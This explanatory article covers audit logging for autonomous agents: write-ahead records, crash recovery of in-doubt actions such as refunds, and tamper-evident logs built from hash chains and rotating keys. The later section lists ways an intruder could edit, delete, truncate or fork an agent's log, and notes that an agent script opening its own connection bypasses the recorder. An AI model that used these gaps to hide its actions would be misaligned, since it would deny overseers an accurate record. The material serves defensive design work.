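# Audit logging for autonomous agents: recording actions before they are taken, and reconstructing them after a crash

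## What an agent's audit log is, and why it may be written before the action

An audit log is a record an organisation keeps of what a system did, so that someone can later establish what happened. An autonomous agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and software carries them out, often many in a row without a person approving each. The most important entries in its log record requests to other systems, such as requests to make a payment, change a database or send an email. Software commonly logs such a request when the reply comes back. Some recent agent designs write one entry before sending the request and a second when the result arrives.

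A hypothetical case shows why an agent might log an action before taking it. A shop's complaint-handling agent decides on an 80-dollar refund for order 5512, sends the request to a payment service, and crashes a fraction of a second later. The shop's software logs a payment only when the service replies, so the log contains nothing about order 5512. An employee who reads it the next morning cannot tell whether the customer has the money, because the log would look the same whether the agent crashed before sending the request or the service paid and replied after the crash. A restarted agent that relies on the log will find an open complaint with no refund and may pay a second time.

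The problem is much older than agents. *Crash Recovery in a Distributed Data Storage System* (Lampson and Sturgis, 1979) describes a program that uses two write commands to move $5 from account A, which holds $10, to account B, which holds $15. If the system crashes between the two writes, A holds $5, B still holds $15, and $5 has disappeared. The paper notes that during recovery it is usually impossible to discover whether a particular action completed. Its remedy is the atomic transaction, a group of writes of which either all take effect or none do. This works because the machines that store the accounts run the recovery algorithm, but the shop cannot make the payment service run one.

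### The agent loop, and where an entry can go

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how OpenAI's coding agent Codex works, and most agents work in broadly the same way. The software around the model, called the harness, assembles a prompt from instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the conversation so far, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a closing message for the user or a tool call, which is a structured request that names a tool and its arguments. The model only produces text, so the harness runs the command or contacts the outside service, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. One turn, from the user's request to the closing message, can contain hundreds of tool calls.

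For the refund, this loop offers five places to write an entry:

- When the model's reply reaches the harness. An entry here shows that the model requested a refund, which the harness may yet refuse or hold for a person's approval.
- After those checks and just before sending, when the harness has the final arguments and the approval in hand.
- When the payment service's reply arrives.
- On the path between the two, in a gateway that relays the agent's requests or in monitoring software at the level of the operating system.
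- At the payment service, in records that the shop does not control. Such a record, kept by the system that received the request, is a counterparty log.

*Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 90 studies published between 2024 and August 2026. It found that most logging methods run inside the harness, in the agent's own runtime or framework, while a smaller group intercepts traffic at a boundary. One boundary tool, AgentSight, attaches probes to the encryption library and the operating system's kernel to capture model traffic and system activity without changing the agent. However, when a probe captures a request to a payment service, someone still has to work out which agent sent it and for what task. Only a few of the surveyed methods log both inside the harness and at a boundary.

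### Four records that are easy to confuse

People speak of "the agent's log" when they mean any of four different things.

A model's own account of its actions doesn't prove that they happened. A Codex turn always ends with a message such as Bolin's example, "I added the architecture.md you asked for", which a model can produce whether or not the file exists. The same caution applies to the reasoning text that a model generates before an action. Wang and colleagues describe Watson, a system that reconstructs plausible reasoning from an agent's inputs and outputs after the event. This may help a developer find a bug, but it produces a hypothesis about the agent rather than a record of it.

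The transcript is the list of messages, tool calls and tool outputs that the harness feeds back to the model. It is closer to the events because the harness copies tool outputs into it directly. But the transcript must fit into the next prompt, so when a Codex conversation grows past a set length, the harness replaces the list with a shorter one, which includes an encrypted item that carries the model's understanding of what went before. An investigator who receives only the current transcript of a long session may therefore find no trace of the refund, even if it went through normally.

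Developers also collect operational traces to debug agents and to monitor cost and speed. A trace consists of spans, each describing one operation, such as a model call or tool call, with its timing, its token use and a link to the operation that started it. Even detailed traces can lack information an investigator needs. Wang and colleagues found that agent logs commonly include inputs, outputs and timings, but fewer approaches record the permissions under which an agent acted. Also, if a tracing library sends a span only after the operation finishes, an operation interrupted by a crash leaves no span.

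An audit log in the strict sense is a record that an organisation keeps as evidence for a reader who was not present and may have no reason to trust the people who ran the agent. That purpose determines its contents. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) proposes recording, for each action, the tool and its arguments, the origin of the inputs that led to it, the approval's identifier, the permission in force, an execution count and a timestamp. In the refund case, the execution count could distinguish one attempt from two.

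The same stored data can supply more than one of these. L3M, a harness built at Amazon (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026), writes every message, tool call and result to an append-only log and recomputes the model's view from it. Rewinding the agent to an earlier turn, or replacing old messages with a summary, changes the view but leaves the earlier records in place. The transcript is a by-product of the log in L3M, whereas in many harnesses it is the only record saved.

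### Logging before acting: databases and file systems

Writing the log entry first is a practice from databases, where it is called write-ahead logging. A database keeps its data on disk in pages, changes them in memory, and copies them back later. If power fails partway through, the disk may hold only some of a transaction's changes. *ARIES* (Mohan, Haderle and colleagues, 1992) describes a recovery method built on the write-ahead rule, which was by then widely accepted. The rule requires the log record of a change to be on stable storage, which survives a system failure, before the changed data overwrites the old version on disk.

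When the account goes from $10 to $5, the database writes a log record with enough information to undo the change (the balance was 10) and to redo it (the balance is now 5). The record is first held in a memory buffer, which a crash would erase, so the database writes the log to disk up to and including that record. The undo information must be on disk before the changed page can overwrite the old one, and the redo information must be on disk before the transaction counts as complete. After a crash, ARIES repeats the logged changes that never reached the disk, then reverses the changes made by unfinished transactions.

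A very important detail of ARIES for agents is that every log record has a sequence number, and every page stores the number of the latest change the database made to it. The recovery program compares the two numbers to tell whether a given change reached the page.

File systems use the same idea and call it an intent log or journal. The file system records the operation it is about to perform, performs it, and then records that it has finished. On restart, it looks for intentions with no matching completion and finishes or reverses those operations. The vocabulary goes back at least to the 1970s, when *Crash Recovery in a Distributed Data Storage System* described a design with a layer named "intentions".

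Agents can use the same ordering as databases, but most of the recovery process does not carry over. A database repairs its own pages, whereas the shop's agent has changed a balance inside a payment company. No page there carries a sequence number from the shop's log, and the shop has nothing of its own to compare with the log to find out whether the refund arrived. An idempotency key, an identifier that the sender attaches to a request so that the receiver can recognise a repeat, partly solves this problem where the receiver supports it. Undoing an action is also difficult. A database can put the 10 back, but nobody can unsend an email, and clawing back a refund requires a new payment, which may fail.

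Balakrishnan, Bharambe and colleagues (2026), in *LogAct*, make a similar argument about agents that write and run their own code. Database recovery relies on structured transactions that the system knows how to redo and undo, but an agent's action may be an arbitrary program, written a moment earlier, that touches several outside services. Restoring a recent snapshot does not help much either, since those services would also have to be restored, for everyone who uses them. Their system, developed at Meta, keeps the write-ahead rule, so the agent must durably append each intended action to a shared log before executing it. After a crash, the agent reads its log, runs exploratory code to find out how far the interrupted action got, and then tries to complete or compensate for it, rather than following a mechanical repair procedure. The LogAct team concede that they cannot guarantee a clean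 state. Eisenach and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in L3M, which stores its records before any effect they authorise leaves the process. Recovery after a crash can restore the conversation exactly and still leave a call that someone must settle with the outside provider.

Recovery and investigation thus use the same entry but require different information from it. A restarted agent needs the arguments of the interrupted call, but has little use for the name of the manager who approved it or for records of calls that finished last month. Mohan and colleagues note that database operators may discard archived log records once backup copies of the database make them unnecessary for repair. If an organisation treats an agent's log the same way, the agent will still work, but the evidence needed for an investigation will be gone.

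### The terms

The two-entry scheme needs a few definitions, which the refund can illustrate. A log that followed the scheme might contain these two records (the format is invented):

```
412  INTENT   agent=complaints/7   tool=payments.refund
              order=5512  amount=80.00  approval=A-9031
              time=14:02:07.318
413  OUTCOME  of=412  status=succeeded  refund=R-20716
              time=14:02:07.902
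```

Record 412 is a write-ahead record. It describes an intended action, and the harness made it durable before sending the request. Record 413 is an outcome record, which gives the result and points back to record 412. Whether a record is durable depends on the kind of failure it must survive. Data that a program has handed to the operating system normally survives a program crash, but a power cut can erase it until it has been flushed to disk (with fsync on Unix-like systems). If the disk fails, the record survives only if there is a copy elsewhere.

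In the opening case, the process died before it could write record 413. Record 412 would then stand alone as a pending record, and the refund would be in doubt, because the shop could prove that the refund was intended but would not know whether it went through. Reconciliation means asking the payment service what happened to order 5512 and logging the answer. The pending record shows the employee which order to ask about and whom to ask, which an empty log could not.

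Writing first has drawbacks besides the delay. The log will include some actions that were never taken, because the harness can crash after writing the record and before sending the request, so anyone who counts write-ahead records as completed actions will count too many. The harness must also hold back the refund if it can't write the record, for example because the log's disk is full. If it sends the refund anyway, the shop could again have a refund with no record of it.

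A log is tamper-resistant if it is hard to alter, for instance because the storage accepts new entries but rejects changes to old ones. It is tamper-evident if later alterations can be detected, even if nothing prevents them. Hash chains, in which each entry contains a cryptographic fingerprint of the previous one, make a log tamper-evident. Writers on agents often blur the difference. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) groups append-only storage, hash chains and recording entries in an external ledger under "tamper-resistant". In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask how agents can log in a "tamper-proof" manner, which is a stronger guarantee than either property provides. The distinction matters in practice because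 an intruder who deletes an entire tamper-evident log still destroys the evidence, even though the deletion is detected.

### What an investigator asks

Someone who opens such a log after an incident wants to know what the agent attempted. The write-ahead record shows this directly if it includes the final arguments, with any changes the harness made, and not just the model's original request.

It can be hard to tell which agent took an action, because one agent can start others and hand them part of its work, and an outside service may receive the same credentials from all of them. L3M gives each agent a path-like name that includes its parent's (alice/main/worker is a child of alice/main), so a reader can trace an action back through the agent's parents. Wang and colleagues found that logs generally record exchanges between agents less consistently than they record each agent's local actions.

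The approval number in record 412 shows under whose authority the agent acted only if it can be traced to a person, or to a rule that a person set. One of the open questions Booth and colleagues list is how to bind an agent's actions back to human authorisation.

Sequence numbers are a safer guide to the order of events than clock times, because clocks on different machines differ. LogAct stores each entry's position in the log and the time of day. But the position gives only the order in which records entered the log. If an agent sends two requests at once, the outside systems may carry them out in the opposite order.

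The agent's own log is weakest on the last question, what effect the action had. An outcome record holds the reply that the harness received, or recorded as received. The log can't establish whether 80 dollars reached the customer, and can at most direct an investigator to the payment service and the customer's bank.

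## What a record written before the action proves after a crash

A write-ahead record is useful after a crash only if the harness does its work in a strict order. Suppose the shop's complaint agent decides to refund 400 dollars on order 6120. The harness then takes six steps:

1. Fix the exact arguments of the call. The harness fills in defaults, runs its checks and collects any approval, and changes nothing afterwards.
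2. Append a write-ahead record with those arguments to the log.
3. Flush the log, and wait until the flush has finished.
4. Send the request to the payment service.
5. Receive the reply.
6. Append an outcome record that points back to the write-ahead record.

The wait in step 3 matters most. If the harness sends the request before the flush finishes, a power cut can erase the record of a request that has already been sent. A crash in step 6 can erase an outcome record that is still in memory, but this is less serious because the log still has the pending record, which is less informative but not false. A harness can therefore write the outcome to disk in the same flush as the next write-ahead record.

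*Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) describes an experimental runtime for agents that follows this order. In one database transaction, the runtime confirms the agent's authority, reserves any one-use approval and stores the intended action. It adds another check immediately before it contacts the outside system, confirming that the permission, the recipient and the other details it relied on still hold, since a manager may have withdrawn the permission in between. The blog post *Your Agent Needs a Write-Ahead Log* suggests that, after the reply, the harness should also read the outside system again and record what it finds before letting the agent move on.

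### What the record has to contain

If the log records only that the agent called the refund tool, a restarted agent can't reliably reconstruct the call. A language model can produce a different call from the same prompt, and the prompt may be lost in the crash. *Tracking State Footprints* (Mraz, Şerban and colleagues, 2027) points out that an agent's context is built from earlier model outputs, so nobody can recompute it from the original inputs. It gives the example of a coding agent that crashes after considering several edits but before writing any. The code is unharmed, but there is no record of what the agent had decided.

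Even a log of every message may not be enough to reproduce a past request exactly. L3M, the Amazon harness, adds short notes to each model request to suit the particular model, and Eisenach and colleagues say that its log does not store them. In the shop's case, a rerun of the complaint agent might settle on 350 dollars or a store credit, and an employee who searched the payment service for that amount would miss the 400-dollar refund.

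The record should also contain the arguments the harness sent, which can differ from the ones the model wrote. *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?* (2026) studied calls that change on the way to execution. One cause is history expansion, a terminal feature that treats certain characters in a command as references to earlier commands. Replaying the same recorded actions through a repaired path fixed 137 of the 173 failures in which the call had changed, and none of the 187 in which it had not. For the changed calls, a log copied from the model's output would have contained commands that no machine ran. The recorder should therefore be as close as possible to the point where the harness sends the call.

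*Auditable Agents* (2026) distinguishes between actions that are "covered" by a log and actions that are "recoverable" from it. If a log records that an agent queried a database but omits the query and the returned data, the action is covered but not recoverable. The paper proposes one score for the share of relevant actions that appear in the log and another for whether enough fields survive to reconstruct each one.

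For the refund, a record that is both covered and recoverable might have these fields:

| Field | In the refund | Why it is there |
|---|---|---|
| Record number | 731 | Fixes the record's place in the log and gives the outcome record something to point to |
| Agent and run | complaints/7, run 52 | Separates the calls of the process that died from those of its replacement |
| Tool and recipient | payments.refund, live service | Identifies whom to ask about the outcome |
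| Exact arguments | order 6120, 400.00 dollars | Identifies what to ask about |
| Idempotency key | rf-6120-1 | Lets the recipient match a repeated request to the original |
| Approval and permission | A-9107, refunds up to 500 dollars | Ties the action to a person, or to a rule in force at that moment |
| Conditions observed | no earlier refund on the order | Shows that a refund found later is not an old one |
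| Evidence to look for | one refund of 400.00 on order 6120 | Gives whoever settles the matter a definite test |
| Time | 10:15:30.100 | Narrows the search in the counterparty log |

The blog post recommends recording the fields that a restarted agent would use: the step, the tool and its arguments, the key, the observed conditions and the expected evidence. It doesn't include the approval. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* does, and recommends recording the policy decision and the chain of delegated permissions at the time of the call, because the final credential alone does not show how the agent came to hold it. It also recommends linking each action to the inputs behind it, and describes these links as the most resource-intensive items to record and search at scale.

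The same work raises a privacy objection. A complete log may contain the customer's personal data, the agent's intermediate reasoning and details of its credentials, which makes the log worth stealing. The work recommends redacting sensitive inputs, but then the log no longer records the exact arguments. One compromise is to store a cryptographic fingerprint of each sensitive value, so that an investigator who later obtains the value from another source can check it against the log. This protects long random values well, but an intruder can recover a short one, such as a four-digit code, by trying every possibility.

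### A refund that crashes at five different points

If nothing goes wrong, the log and the events around it look like this (the figures are invented, and the lines without a number are events that the log does not contain):

```
731  INTENT   run=complaints/7-52   tool=payments.refund
              order=6120  amount=400.00  key=rf-6120-1
              approval=A-9107  time=10:15:30.100
     ....     flush finishes          10:15:30.104
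     ....     request leaves          10:15:30.106
     ....     service pays            10:15:30.390
     ....     reply arrives           10:15:30.520
732  OUTCOME  of=731  status=succeeded  refund=R-31877
              time=10:15:30.521
```

A harness that logs afterwards writes a single entry when the call returns. *AgentRewind* (2026) describes a system that keeps records of this kind and uses them to restart an agent from an earlier point in its work. Each tool record contains the tool's name, arguments, returned value and any error, so it can't be complete until the call is over. This suits the system's purpose, because a restarted agent can reuse the stored result of a finished call instead of repeating the call. A call that was under way at the crash has no stored result.

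The table compares the two methods at five moments when the machine might lose power, assuming that each finished record has reached the disk.

| Moment of the crash | Has the service paid? | Left by logging before | Left by logging after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:15:30.102, before the flush finishes | No | Usually nothing | Nothing |
| 10:15:30.105, flushed but not sent | No | 731, pending | Nothing |
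| 10:15:30.200, request in transit | Not yet, and perhaps never | 731, pending | Nothing |
| 10:15:30.450, paid but reply not logged | Yes | 731, pending | Nothing |
| 10:15:30.600, outcome recorded | Yes | 731 and 732 | One complete record |

If the harness logs only after acting, an empty log doesn't show whether the refund was sent, as with order 5512. If it logs before acting, an empty log means that it never sent the request. The entry is "usually nothing" because the data may reach the disk before the flush call returns. If the crash falls between the two, the shop will find an ordinary pending record for a refund that was never sent.

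Tracing tools are often weaker than either column. OpenTelemetry's *Tracing SDK*, the specification for a widely used open tracing standard, defines two built-in ways of handling finished spans and none for unfinished ones. The simple version passes on each span as soon as it ends. The batching version collects finished spans and by default sends them every five seconds, or sooner if 512 have accumulated. With batching, the span for a refund that ended at 10:15:30.521 could still be in memory when the power failed at 10:15:30.600, and the trace would then lack a completed refund.

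The write-ahead record is better written in the code that executes the tool call than in the hook that the specification provides for the start of a span. Implementations are required to accept custom code in this hook, but it runs on the same thread as the operation, and the specification advises that it should not block or raise an exception. A hook that follows this advice can't wait for a flush or stop the refund if the flush fails.

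Some monitoring companies have changed their tools for this reason. Newberg (2024), a co-founder of the monitoring company Embrace, describes customers whose apps crashed when a user began a large upload and then switched to another app, which led the operating system to kill the process. Embrace considered reporting spans only when they ended, but rejected the idea because customers would never have seen the failed uploads.

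### What follows from a record, and from its absence

Under two conditions, a log written before the action supports this chain of implications:

> the service acted on the agent's request ⇒ the harness sent the request ⇒ the log contains a write-ahead record

If there is no record of a request after a crash, the harness did not send it, provided that every call passes through the recorder and that the flush really puts the data on disk. The first condition fails if the agent can run a script that opens its own connection. A record doesn't prove that the harness sent the request, and a sent request doesn't prove that the service acted on it. If the harness instead logs each call after it completes, a record proves that the call completed, but a missing record doesn't show whether the call was made.

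Zhang writes the rule for Agent libOS as a formula with the same direction: if the runtime contacted a provider, then a stored intent exists, the request had passed its authority checks, and the two are linked. Zhang calls this deliberately weaker than a guarantee that the action took effect. The rule has a narrow exception. Before certain operations on a Git repository, the runtime may read the repository without a stored intent. An investigator has to know about any such exception, because a missing record doesn't show that an exempt call never happened.

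The chain also lets an investigator put limits on a loss. Suppose the shop's log for a morning contains 60 write-ahead records for refunds, of which 57 have successful outcomes, one has a definite refusal and two are pending. If the replies were truthful, the service accepted at least 57 of these requests and at most 59. If the pending records are for 400 and 80 dollars, at most 480 dollars of requested refunds are unaccounted for. A log written only after each action would contain 58 entries and would put no upper limit on what else the agent might have sent.

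These figures count requests, and a single request can have more than one effect. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) presents a test environment of simulated services in which one fault makes the network deliver a single request twice. The service acts on both copies, and the agent sees an ordinary success. Software beneath the recorder can also repeat a request without writing a second record. So the customer could have received 800 dollars even though record 731 has a successful outcome.

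### Why the harness cannot tell where the request stopped

Three of the five crashes in the table leave the same pending record, and more careful logging on the shop's side cannot fully distinguish them. Computer scientists illustrate the reason with a story about two generals. The generals are camped on opposite sides of an enemy valley and will win only if they attack together. They can communicate only by messenger, and the enemy may capture any messenger.

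Suppose some plan guaranteed agreement, and take the one that needs the fewest messages. The general who sends the last message cannot find out whether it arrived, so he must act the same way in either case. The other general must therefore also act correctly if the message never comes. The plan would then work without its last message, which contradicts the assumption that it needs the fewest, so no plan can guarantee agreement.

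The refund needs a request and a reply. If no reply reaches the log, either the request or the reply may have been lost, and the shop has the same evidence in both cases. Adding a message to confirm the reply would only move the uncertainty to the payment service. In lecture notes for a university systems course, Dahlin likewise concludes that when a sender crashes or gives up after a hundred attempts, the receiver may or may not have the message.

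Dahlin's notes then describe a related problem that can be solved, making two machines either both act or both refrain, though not necessarily at the same moment. The standard method is two-phase commit. A coordinator asks each participating database whether it can carry out its part of a transaction. Before voting yes, a database forces a record of that vote to disk, and after that it may neither complete nor cancel its part until the coordinator announces a decision. If the coordinator fails at this point, the database has a record of its vote but no decision, and the transaction is in doubt. Gray and Lamport (2004) write in *Consensus on Transaction Commit* that the classic protocol "blocks if the coordinator fails".

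A pending refund is in doubt in much the same way, but the shop has less protection than the database. The database can keep the affected data locked until the coordinator recovers and supplies the decision from its log. The payment service hasn't guaranteed that it will report the refund's outcome to the shop, and an employee may refund the same order by hand while the shop waits.

Some versions of two-phase commit also let a recovering machine treat a transaction as cancelled if no log contains evidence of a decision to go ahead. This is safe because the coordinator must log a decision to go ahead before announcing it. Once the payment service has the request, it doesn't wait for the shop to log anything, so the shop can't presume that a refund without an outcome record was cancelled.

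An immediate lookup of the refund can be misleading, as Li proves for services that do not recognise repeated requests. Suppose the harness stops waiting at time t₀, and its policy is to look for the refund and resend the request if it finds none. Let T be the longest this policy would take to finish the job if the original request were lost, and let λ be the delay before a new refund becomes visible to a lookup. Suppose the request was only slow, and the service acts on it at t₀ + δ, where δ is greater than T + λ. Until the harness resends, every lookup returns exactly what it would have returned if the request were lost, so the harness resends and the customer receives two refunds. If T is ten minutes and λ is two, any request the service acts on more than twelve minutes after the harness stops waiting causes a duplicate.

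A known limit on how long a request can remain in transit would solve the problem, because the harness could wait for that time plus the visibility delay before doing the lookup. Few services publish such a limit, according to Li. An empty lookup a few seconds after the crash is therefore not enough to close record 731 as a refund that never happened.

### Recovery in Agent libOS, and an extra marker

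Zhang's runtime treats the actions it finds at restart in one of three ways, according to how far each might have got:

- If no stored intent exists, the runtime concludes that the operation never reached the provider.
- If an intent exists and the runtime can certify that sending had not begun, it abandons the intent and releases what it had reserved. A manager's one-use approval becomes usable again.
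- If sending may have begun, the outcome stays unknown. The runtime does not resend the request, and the approval does not become available for another attempt. It may look for a receipt from the provider, but only if the rules for that provider include a routine for doing so.

Zhang explicitly does not accept a missing response, a timeout or the death of the process as evidence that the provider did nothing. Under this rule, if the 400-dollar request never left the shop, the manager must approve the refund a second time. That takes a few minutes, whereas releasing the approval too early could cost another 400 dollars.

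A harness can easily certify that sending had not begun while its process is alive, for instance when a final check fails and the code returns before contacting anyone. After a crash only the log remains, and a write-ahead record alone doesn't show how far the process got. The harness can reduce this uncertainty by writing a second record, a "sending now" marker, and flushing it immediately before sending the request. If the log has the write-ahead record but no marker, the harness had not sent the request. If the marker is present, the process may have sent the request or crashed just before sending it, and the shop still does not know whether the service paid.

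The longer the harness waits between writing the record and sending the request, the more the marker justifies a second flush. If the harness writes the record in the evening and a manager approves the refund the next morning, a crash during the night almost certainly falls before the marker, and the shop can safely start again. If the request leaves two milliseconds after the record, the marker adds very little information. If the harness writes the marker after sending the request instead of before, finding the marker still shows that the request left, but a missing marker doesn't rule that out.

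All of this assumes that the old process is dead. A process that has only stalled could resume and send the refund after its replacement has declared it unsent. Zhang's runtime guards against this by requiring an exclusive lease on its database. Balakrishnan and colleagues describe how a LogAct component shuts itself down when it sees a successor's entry in the shared log. Neither measure can recall a request already on the network.

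### How to treat a pending record

A restarted harness should never delete a pending record or overwrite it with a newer status. Either change would destroy the only evidence of what was uncertain at the time of the crash. New information belongs in new records. Suppose the process died after the service had paid but before it could log the reply. The log after the restart might continue like this:

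```
732  NOTE     of=731  interrupted  outcome=unknown
              found_by=complaints/7-53  time=10:22:04.870
733  OUTCOME  of=731  status=succeeded  refund=R-31877
              source=lookup  time=10:22:06.015
```

According to the note, the crash happened between 10:15:30 and 10:22:04. An investigator can compare that interval with the payment service's records. The source field in record 733 shows that the shop learned of the refund from a later lookup, not from the original reply.

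The wording of the note matters because the agent may read it too. According to Eisenach and colleagues, when L3M restarts, it closes whatever the dead process left open the same way an ordinary interruption would. If a harness closes an interrupted refund with the word "cancelled", the agent may reasonably conclude that no money moved and issue a second refund.

For the same reason, a harness must not turn "unknown" into "failed". *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) observes that most agent systems assume a tool call either succeeds or fails. A status field with only those two values cannot represent an interrupted refund whose outcome is unknown. An error message from the service does not always show whether the action happened. In Li's simulated services, a refusal because of too many requests means that nothing happened, but a general server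 error can arrive whether or not the service carried out the action. A log therefore needs a separate status for calls that the service definitely refused.

A false "failed" entry does the most damage when someone is deciding whether to retry. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) tests how agents respond to calls that time out, and counts a retry as justified only if the service guarantees that it will recognise the repeat or there is proof that the first attempt did not execute. A "failed" entry looks like that proof, but it isn't if the harness wrote it only because the call timed out.

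The outcomes of some pending actions will never be known. One of Li's simulated social platforms can't list past posts, so an agent whose post timed out can't check whether it went through. The log should then keep the unknown status permanently, even when the organisation trims its old records. Agent libOS can shorten the stored contents of finished calls to a summary and later to a fingerprint, but Zhang specifies that this process must not make an unknown action look finished.

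### When the log cannot be written

If the disk is full and the flush fails, the harness can refuse to send the refund or send it without a record. The main argument for refusing is that once an investigator learns the agent sometimes acts without a record, a missing record anywhere in the log no longer shows that the agent did nothing. The gaps are also unlikely to be random, since overloaded machines and broken networks cause both logging failures and crashes. An intruder could also fill the disk and then use the agent without leaving a record.

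The objection is that everything else stops when the log fails. LogAct assumes a durable and highly available log, and Balakrishnan and colleagues acknowledge that the failure of a single component can halt their system. A shop can go an hour without automatic refunds, but an agent that blocks stolen bank cards or restarts failed hospital servers may do more harm by stopping than by acting without a record.

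OpenTelemetry does the opposite for traces. When its batching queue reaches the default limit of 2,048 spans, it drops new ones, and when an export fails, it discards the batch. That is reasonable for diagnostic data, because a fault in the monitoring should not stop the program it monitors. But a span may then be missing because of a crash, a full queue or a failed export, so an investigator can't infer anything from its absence.

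The best policy probably depends on the type of call. *Your Agent Needs a Write-Ahead Log* treats read-only actions as easy to repeat and reserves its protocol for actions that change something. This division is reasonable for recovery, but someone investigating a data theft will want to know what the agent read. Refusing to act without a record seems right for payments, outgoing messages, deletions and access to sensitive data, where a delay is usually tolerable.

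For emergency actions during a log outage, an organisation can keep a second log on separate storage or decide in advance which calls may proceed unrecorded. If it allows unrecorded calls, the harness should record when the outage started and ended as soon as the log works again. The investigator then knows the period in which a call may have run without a record, and can still rely on the log outside that period.

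### How many actions one crash can leave in doubt

The number of calls that a harness allows to run at once limits how many actions a crash can leave in doubt. If the complaint agent waits for each outcome before sending the next request, a crash leaves at most one pending record. If it allows ten requests at a time, a crash can leave up to ten, and the crash of a machine running twenty such agents could leave 200. Running fewer calls at once is slower. If each refund takes half a second, an agent that works one call at a time makes two refunds a second, while an agent that runs ten in parallel makes 20.

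Existing designs differ in how many actions a crash can leave in doubt. Balakrishnan and colleagues note that a correct LogAct system without failures has at most one intended action in progress in its shared log. L3M, by Eisenach and colleagues, allows at most one open model call per agent, but it runs tools outside the process that writes the log so that the agent can handle mail while a slow tool is running. The limit on model calls therefore does not limit the number of outside actions in doubt.

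The limit also depends on how the harness treats timeouts. If it stops waiting for a slow refund and starts the next one, the first refund is still in doubt, but the harness no longer counts it as running. An hour of timeouts can then produce dozens of pending records without a crash. To keep the limit, the harness has to leave the slot occupied until someone resolves the refund, so a slow payment service will eventually stop the agent.

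Finally, one pending record can cover many effects. Li's test environment includes a batch request that times out after the service processes only the first half. If the shop's agent submits 50 refunds in one batch and crashes, the log contains a single pending record, and between 0 and 50 customers may have received refunds.

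## How a log can reveal tampering, and why crashes make this harder

The inferences in the previous section hold only if nobody has changed the log since the agent wrote it. An intruder who tricked the complaint agent into paying refunds would want to delete the records of them. An employee who approved a doubtful refund, or the shop itself in a dispute with its insurer, might want to alter the records.

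Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, present a tamper-evident log for agents and list what someone who takes over the agent's machine could do to it. Applied to the 400-dollar refund in record 731, and with removal of the end counted separately, the list is:

- Edit: change 400 dollars to 40.
- Delete: remove record 731 and leave its neighbours in place.
- Reorder: move a manager's approval ahead of a refund that it actually followed.
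- Truncate: remove record 731 and everything after it.
- Fork: keep two versions of the log that agree up to record 730 and differ afterwards, and show one to the customer's bank and the other to the insurer.

The methods below make a log tamper-evident, but each detects only some of the changes on the list. Schneier and Kelsey, in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, point out that preventing deletion requires hardware that cannot erase what it has written, such as a write-once disk or a paper printout.

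### Fingerprints and chains

A cryptographic hash function, written H, turns data of any length into a short fingerprint. In practice nobody can find two different inputs with the same fingerprint. Storing a plain fingerprint beside each entry achieves little, because an intruder who edits the entry can compute a new fingerprint for it. A message authentication code, or MAC, mixes in a secret key K. The result is a tag for each entry mᵢ:

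> tagᵢ = MAC(K, mᵢ)

Without K, the intruder can't produce a valid tag for an altered entry. But each tag covers only its own entry, so the intruder can still delete an entry together with its tag, or swap two entries, and every remaining tag will be valid.

A hash chain can reveal such deletions and swaps. In *Agent Flight Recorder*, entry eᵢ stores this link to the one before it:

> eᵢ.prev = H(eᵢ₋₁)

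Here is an invented log of five entries:

```
entry 1   START    run=52                       prev=0
entry 2   APPROVAL A-9107  order=6120           prev=H(entry 1)
entry 3   INTENT   refund 400.00  order=6120    prev=H(entry 2)
entry 4   OUTCOME  of=3  succeeded              prev=H(entry 3)
entry 5   INTENT   email to customer            prev=H(entry 4)
```

Suppose someone changes 400 to 40 in entry 3. The link from entry 3 back to entry 2 is still valid, because entry 2 has not changed. But entry 4 contains the fingerprint of the old entry 3, which no longer matches. Deleting entry 3 or swapping it with entry 2 also breaks a link.

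Suppose someone removes entry 5 instead. Nothing in the first four entries depends on it, so every remaining link still checks out and they form a valid log. Only someone who already has entry 5, or its fingerprint, can detect that the end is missing.

The chain also contains no secret, so whoever edits entry 3 can recompute the link in entry 4, then the one in entry 5, and the chain will be consistent again. A plain hash chain therefore reveals such an edit only to a reader who has a trustworthy copy of the latest fingerprint from somewhere else.

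### Keys that change with every entry

A secret key would stop an intruder from recomputing the chain, but the logging machine needs the key to write entries, so an intruder who takes over the machine gets the key too. The standard solution is to compute a new key from the old one after every entry, using a calculation that nobody can reverse, and then destroy the old key. This gives the log forward integrity, meaning an intruder who takes over the machine cannot alter earlier entries without detection. Ma and Tsudik, in *A New Approach to Secure Logging*, credit Bellare and Yee with first defining this property for audit logs in the late 1990s.

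Schneier and Kelsey combine changing keys with a hash chain. If mⱼ is the j-th entry, which their design also encrypts, the machine computes:

> Yⱼ = H(Yⱼ₋₁, mⱼ)  (the chain)
>
> Zⱼ = MAC(Aⱼ, Yⱼ)  (the tag)
>
> Aⱼ₊₁ = H(Aⱼ)  (the next key)

The machine shares the starting key A₀ with a trusted machine elsewhere. After writing entry 5, it holds only A₆. An intruder who breaks in then can compute A₇ and every later key but can't work back to A₃, so they can't make a valid tag for a changed entry 3. The trusted machine can recompute every key from A₀ and check every tag.

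Schneier and Kelsey note that this does not protect the latest entry if an attacker takes control before the machine has replaced that entry's key. Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging*, address the same problem with Nitro, which logs activity at the level of the operating system. An attack can progress from its first traces to full control of the machine before a logger that delays signing has protected those traces, so Nitro signs each entry and replaces the key immediately.

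This is another reason for agents to log before acting, although it is an inference from how the keys work, not an experimental result. Suppose the agent runs a downloaded script that takes over its machine. If the harness logs commands only after they finish, the intruder controls the machine before the entry exists. If the harness writes the record, tags it and replaces the key before running the script, the intruder can't rewrite that command's record without detection.

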